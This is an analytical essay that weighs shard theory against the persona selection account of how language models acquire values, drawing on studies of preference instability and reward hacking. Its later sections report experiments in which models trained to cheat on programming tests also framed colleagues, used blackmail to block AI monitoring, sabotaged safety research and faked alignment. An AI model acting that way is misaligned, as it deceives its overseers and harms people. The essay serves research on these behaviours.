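Khan and colleagues found similar instability in five leading models of the time. Reversing the order of the answers on an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In a simulated hiring task, the models' preferences between cover letters changed when the models had to explain their reasons first.

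Shard theory attributes the dependence of values on context to past rewards, but nobody has suggested what in a model's training would make it value different things when "very important" comes last on a list. Counting all these results in favor of the theory just because they show an effect of context would mean counting noise as support too.

Studies from 2026 differ on how large these effects are. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. The models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time when the wording stressed the risk to the individual, and 68.8% of the time when it stressed cooperation. This is only one problem, but a model maximizing a fixed objective over outcomes should have answered both versions the same way.

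*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) found more stability. It gave eight models dilemmas between competing values, each told in five ways, and each model made the same choice all five times in 57% to 69% of cases. If a model gives its usual answer with probability $p$ each time, the chance of five matching answers is

$$p^5 + (1-p)^5$$

which means that $p$ was roughly 90% to 93%. The paper also reports that at least three of the five answers agreed in every case, but if each dilemma had two options, that had to happen. The models were least consistent when the two values were closely related, such as security and concern for everyone's welfare. A fixed ranking with some noise would probably produce that pattern too, because small nudges matter most when two options are nearly equal.

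Models also differ a lot in how they respond to context. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models across eight framings of a choice between short-term and long-term rewards. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed. Some framings shifted the choices of different model families in opposite directions. Shard theory should be able to explain such differences by differences in training. That would be a good test of the theory, but companies seldom publish enough about their training for outsiders to try it.

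### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

A preference that shows up only in questionnaires might not matter much. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' stated preferences affect their work. They first repeated the earlier procedure with seven models, and the fitted scores predicted 94.4% of new choices. So these models had coherent rankings by the standard of *Utility Engineering*.

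The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Each model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for some outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome.

| What changed in the prompt | How often judges preferred the first version |
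|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort instead of no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models could do better work, since they did so when urged to in the prompt. But their work was not detectably better when they were offered an outcome their earlier answers had strongly favored, even saving 1,000 lives, than when they were offered nothing.

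This result fits shard theory better than the other results on coherence do. A shard theorist could say that whatever produces the A-or-B answers has no influence on how carefully a model writes, because training never rewarded the two together. But no shard theorist seems to have predicted this, and a single objective can explain it too. A model that cared only about following instructions would try harder when told to and ignore the sponsor. The harmful outcomes complicate both explanations because they made the work worse, so some of what training taught the models about harm affects their essays.

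Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models of the time because of the cost, and those are the ones that matter most to the commenter's forecast. To test the forecast directly, one could fit a model's scores in one kind of situation and see how much worse they predict its choices in another:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy in the same situation} - \text{accuracy in a new situation}$$

The commenter should expect the gap to shrink as models become more capable, while Turner should expect it to stay large. *Utility Engineering* showed that the first term rises with capability. The evidence so far partly supports each side, but none of these studies measured how the gap changes, so the wager on GPT-4 remains unresolved.

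### Cheating that spreads

The other test is whether a model's training history predicts where a behavior will appear. The best-known evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that allowed cheating. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to cheat, and then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

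Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They then put the model in different situations. In one, it worked as an assistant at a trading firm and found out that the firm would expand its role if one more human manager broke the rules, which it could bring about by framing a colleague. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system for monitoring AIs. Misconduct in such situations clearly increased over training runs in which the model learned to cheat, but not over runs in which it never did.

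On a plain reading, shard theory would have predicted cheating mainly when the model writes code for automatic tests, because that is the situation in which reward strengthened the cheating. Framing a colleague by email has little in common with that situation, so this result is evidence against the simplest version of the theory.

A shard theorist can reply that the resemblance lies in the model's thoughts. If the model was computing something like "get around the people checking my work" when it received the reward, then the reward strengthened that computation, which could apply in an office as well as in a programming test. This reply fits the theory, since Turner's argument about the robot and the trash can works the same way. But the theorist is picking the relevant similarity after seeing where the misconduct appeared. If the cheating had stayed within programming, the same theorist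 could have said that the reward strengthened a computation about tests.

A further finding fits the reply better. MacDiarmid's group found that the spread largely stopped when they told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny used similar prompts, including the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their model still learned to cheat, but it scored about as well on the misconduct tests as models that had never learned to. Another group that tried to replicate the work in 2026 found no measurable benefit from such prompts. The cheating and the reward were the same with or without permission. But permission could well make a difference if the effect of a reward depends on what the model was computing when it arrived, because a model with permission could cheat while computing something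 like "do as the instructions allow".

### Characters learned from text

A rival explanation is that training selects among characters the model has already learned. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set it out in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from Anthropic, and credited the basic idea to earlier writers. A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, which requires modeling the people and fictional characters in it. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly interact with.

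On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. We can write this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{reply}, \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{character}) \times P(\text{character})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being honest and 1% to it being a schemer. An honest assistant cheats on a test 1% of the time and a schemer 50% of the time. After one example of cheating, the probability of the schemer rises to about 34%, and after two it is about 96%. A schemer would also frame a colleague, so the model becomes more likely to do that too. If the prompt permits cheating, an honest assistant may be as likely to cheat as a schemer, and then the example doesn't change the probabilities. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising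 a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

This explains both the spread and the effect of permission more simply than shard theory does. It also explains cases that involve no reward, such as the earlier finding that a model trained to imitate examples of insecure code may go on to express a wish to harm people. Shard theory can explain this only by treating imitation as a kind of reinforcement. There is also some evidence from inside the networks. In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that increased after such training and also occurred when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening or weakening the pattern changed how badly the model behaved.

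But the character account mostly explains results that researchers already had. Marks and colleagues describe several of those results as surprising, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the account covers. They also discuss behavior that seems not to fit it, such as models saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, contradicting themselves about whether 3 + 5 = 8, and obeying harmful requests followed by a string of gibberish. They answer that the model was trying to portray the Assistant and did it badly, which is plausible for the arithmetic mistakes. They say that behavior very unlike that of any person or character would be evidence against the account, but admit that such cases are often difficult to judge. If human-like behavior supports the account and strange behavior can be explained as a bad portrayal, it is hard to see what else would count against it.

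Both accounts need some addition to explain the results of inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost completely prevented the wider misconduct from three sets of bad examples, but the model still learned the narrow behavior in those examples. If the added sentence simply became part of the situation that activates the behavior, as a shard theorist might suppose, the narrow behavior should also have faded when the sentence was removed. If the sentence explained the examples away as the work of an evil character, the ordinary Assistant should have had no reason to learn the narrow behavior.

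### Permission in advance

Jose and Stastny also ran an experiment on which the two accounts seem to conflict. They first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. They then trained it on the programming tasks without giving it permission in the prompt.

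Reading documents that said good assistants hack made the models' misconduct worse, although the character account suggests it should have helped. On a scale where higher scores mean more misconduct, these models scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Marks and colleagues argue that a model can learn about the Assistant from statements as well as from examples, and cite a model that began answering in German as "Pangolin" after reading that an assistant named Pangolin does so. If they are right, a model that has read that good assistants hack should not conclude from its own hacking that it is a bad one.

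Shard theory fits this result a little better because it emphasizes what the model computes when it is rewarded. A sentence in the prompt is part of the model's input at that moment, while something the model once read may play no part in the computation. But this explanation also comes after the fact, and a shard theorist might just as easily have predicted the opposite, since the model approved of its cheating whenever it was asked.

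In a companion experiment, however, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to cheat took on those opinions, although no reward had depended on them. The character account would predict this result, but shard theory has no obvious explanation for it. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the association between cheating and bad character.

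### Predictions in advance

No shard theorist seems to have published a forecast of how far reward hacking would spread or what effect permission would have. Neither Turner nor Pope seems to have checked the theory against these results since 2025. The closest thing to a prediction is Turner's 2022 principle that reward strengthens whatever the agent was computing at the time. It makes the effect of permission unsurprising, but it gives no estimate of how far the cheating should spread, and a forecaster would have needed to know what the model was computing.

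Khan and colleagues recommend preregistering studies of models' preferences, and preregistration would help here too. Researchers could train a model on programming tasks, each labeled with the name of one of two imaginary companies, rewarding cheating under one name and making it impossible under the other. They could then give the trading firm each name in turn and count how often the model frames a colleague. Shard theory predicts more misconduct under the name that went with successful cheating. The simplest character account predicts about the same amount under both, since users meet the same Assistant either way.

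*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common methods of preventing this kind of misconduct can instead hide it, so that a model may seem well behaved until something in the context triggers it. This hints at an outcome closer to what shard theory predicts. However, a defender of the character account could answer that the model has learned two characters and uses the context to decide which one to play. To distinguish the two accounts, the defender would have to say beforehand how two such characters would behave differently from two shards.
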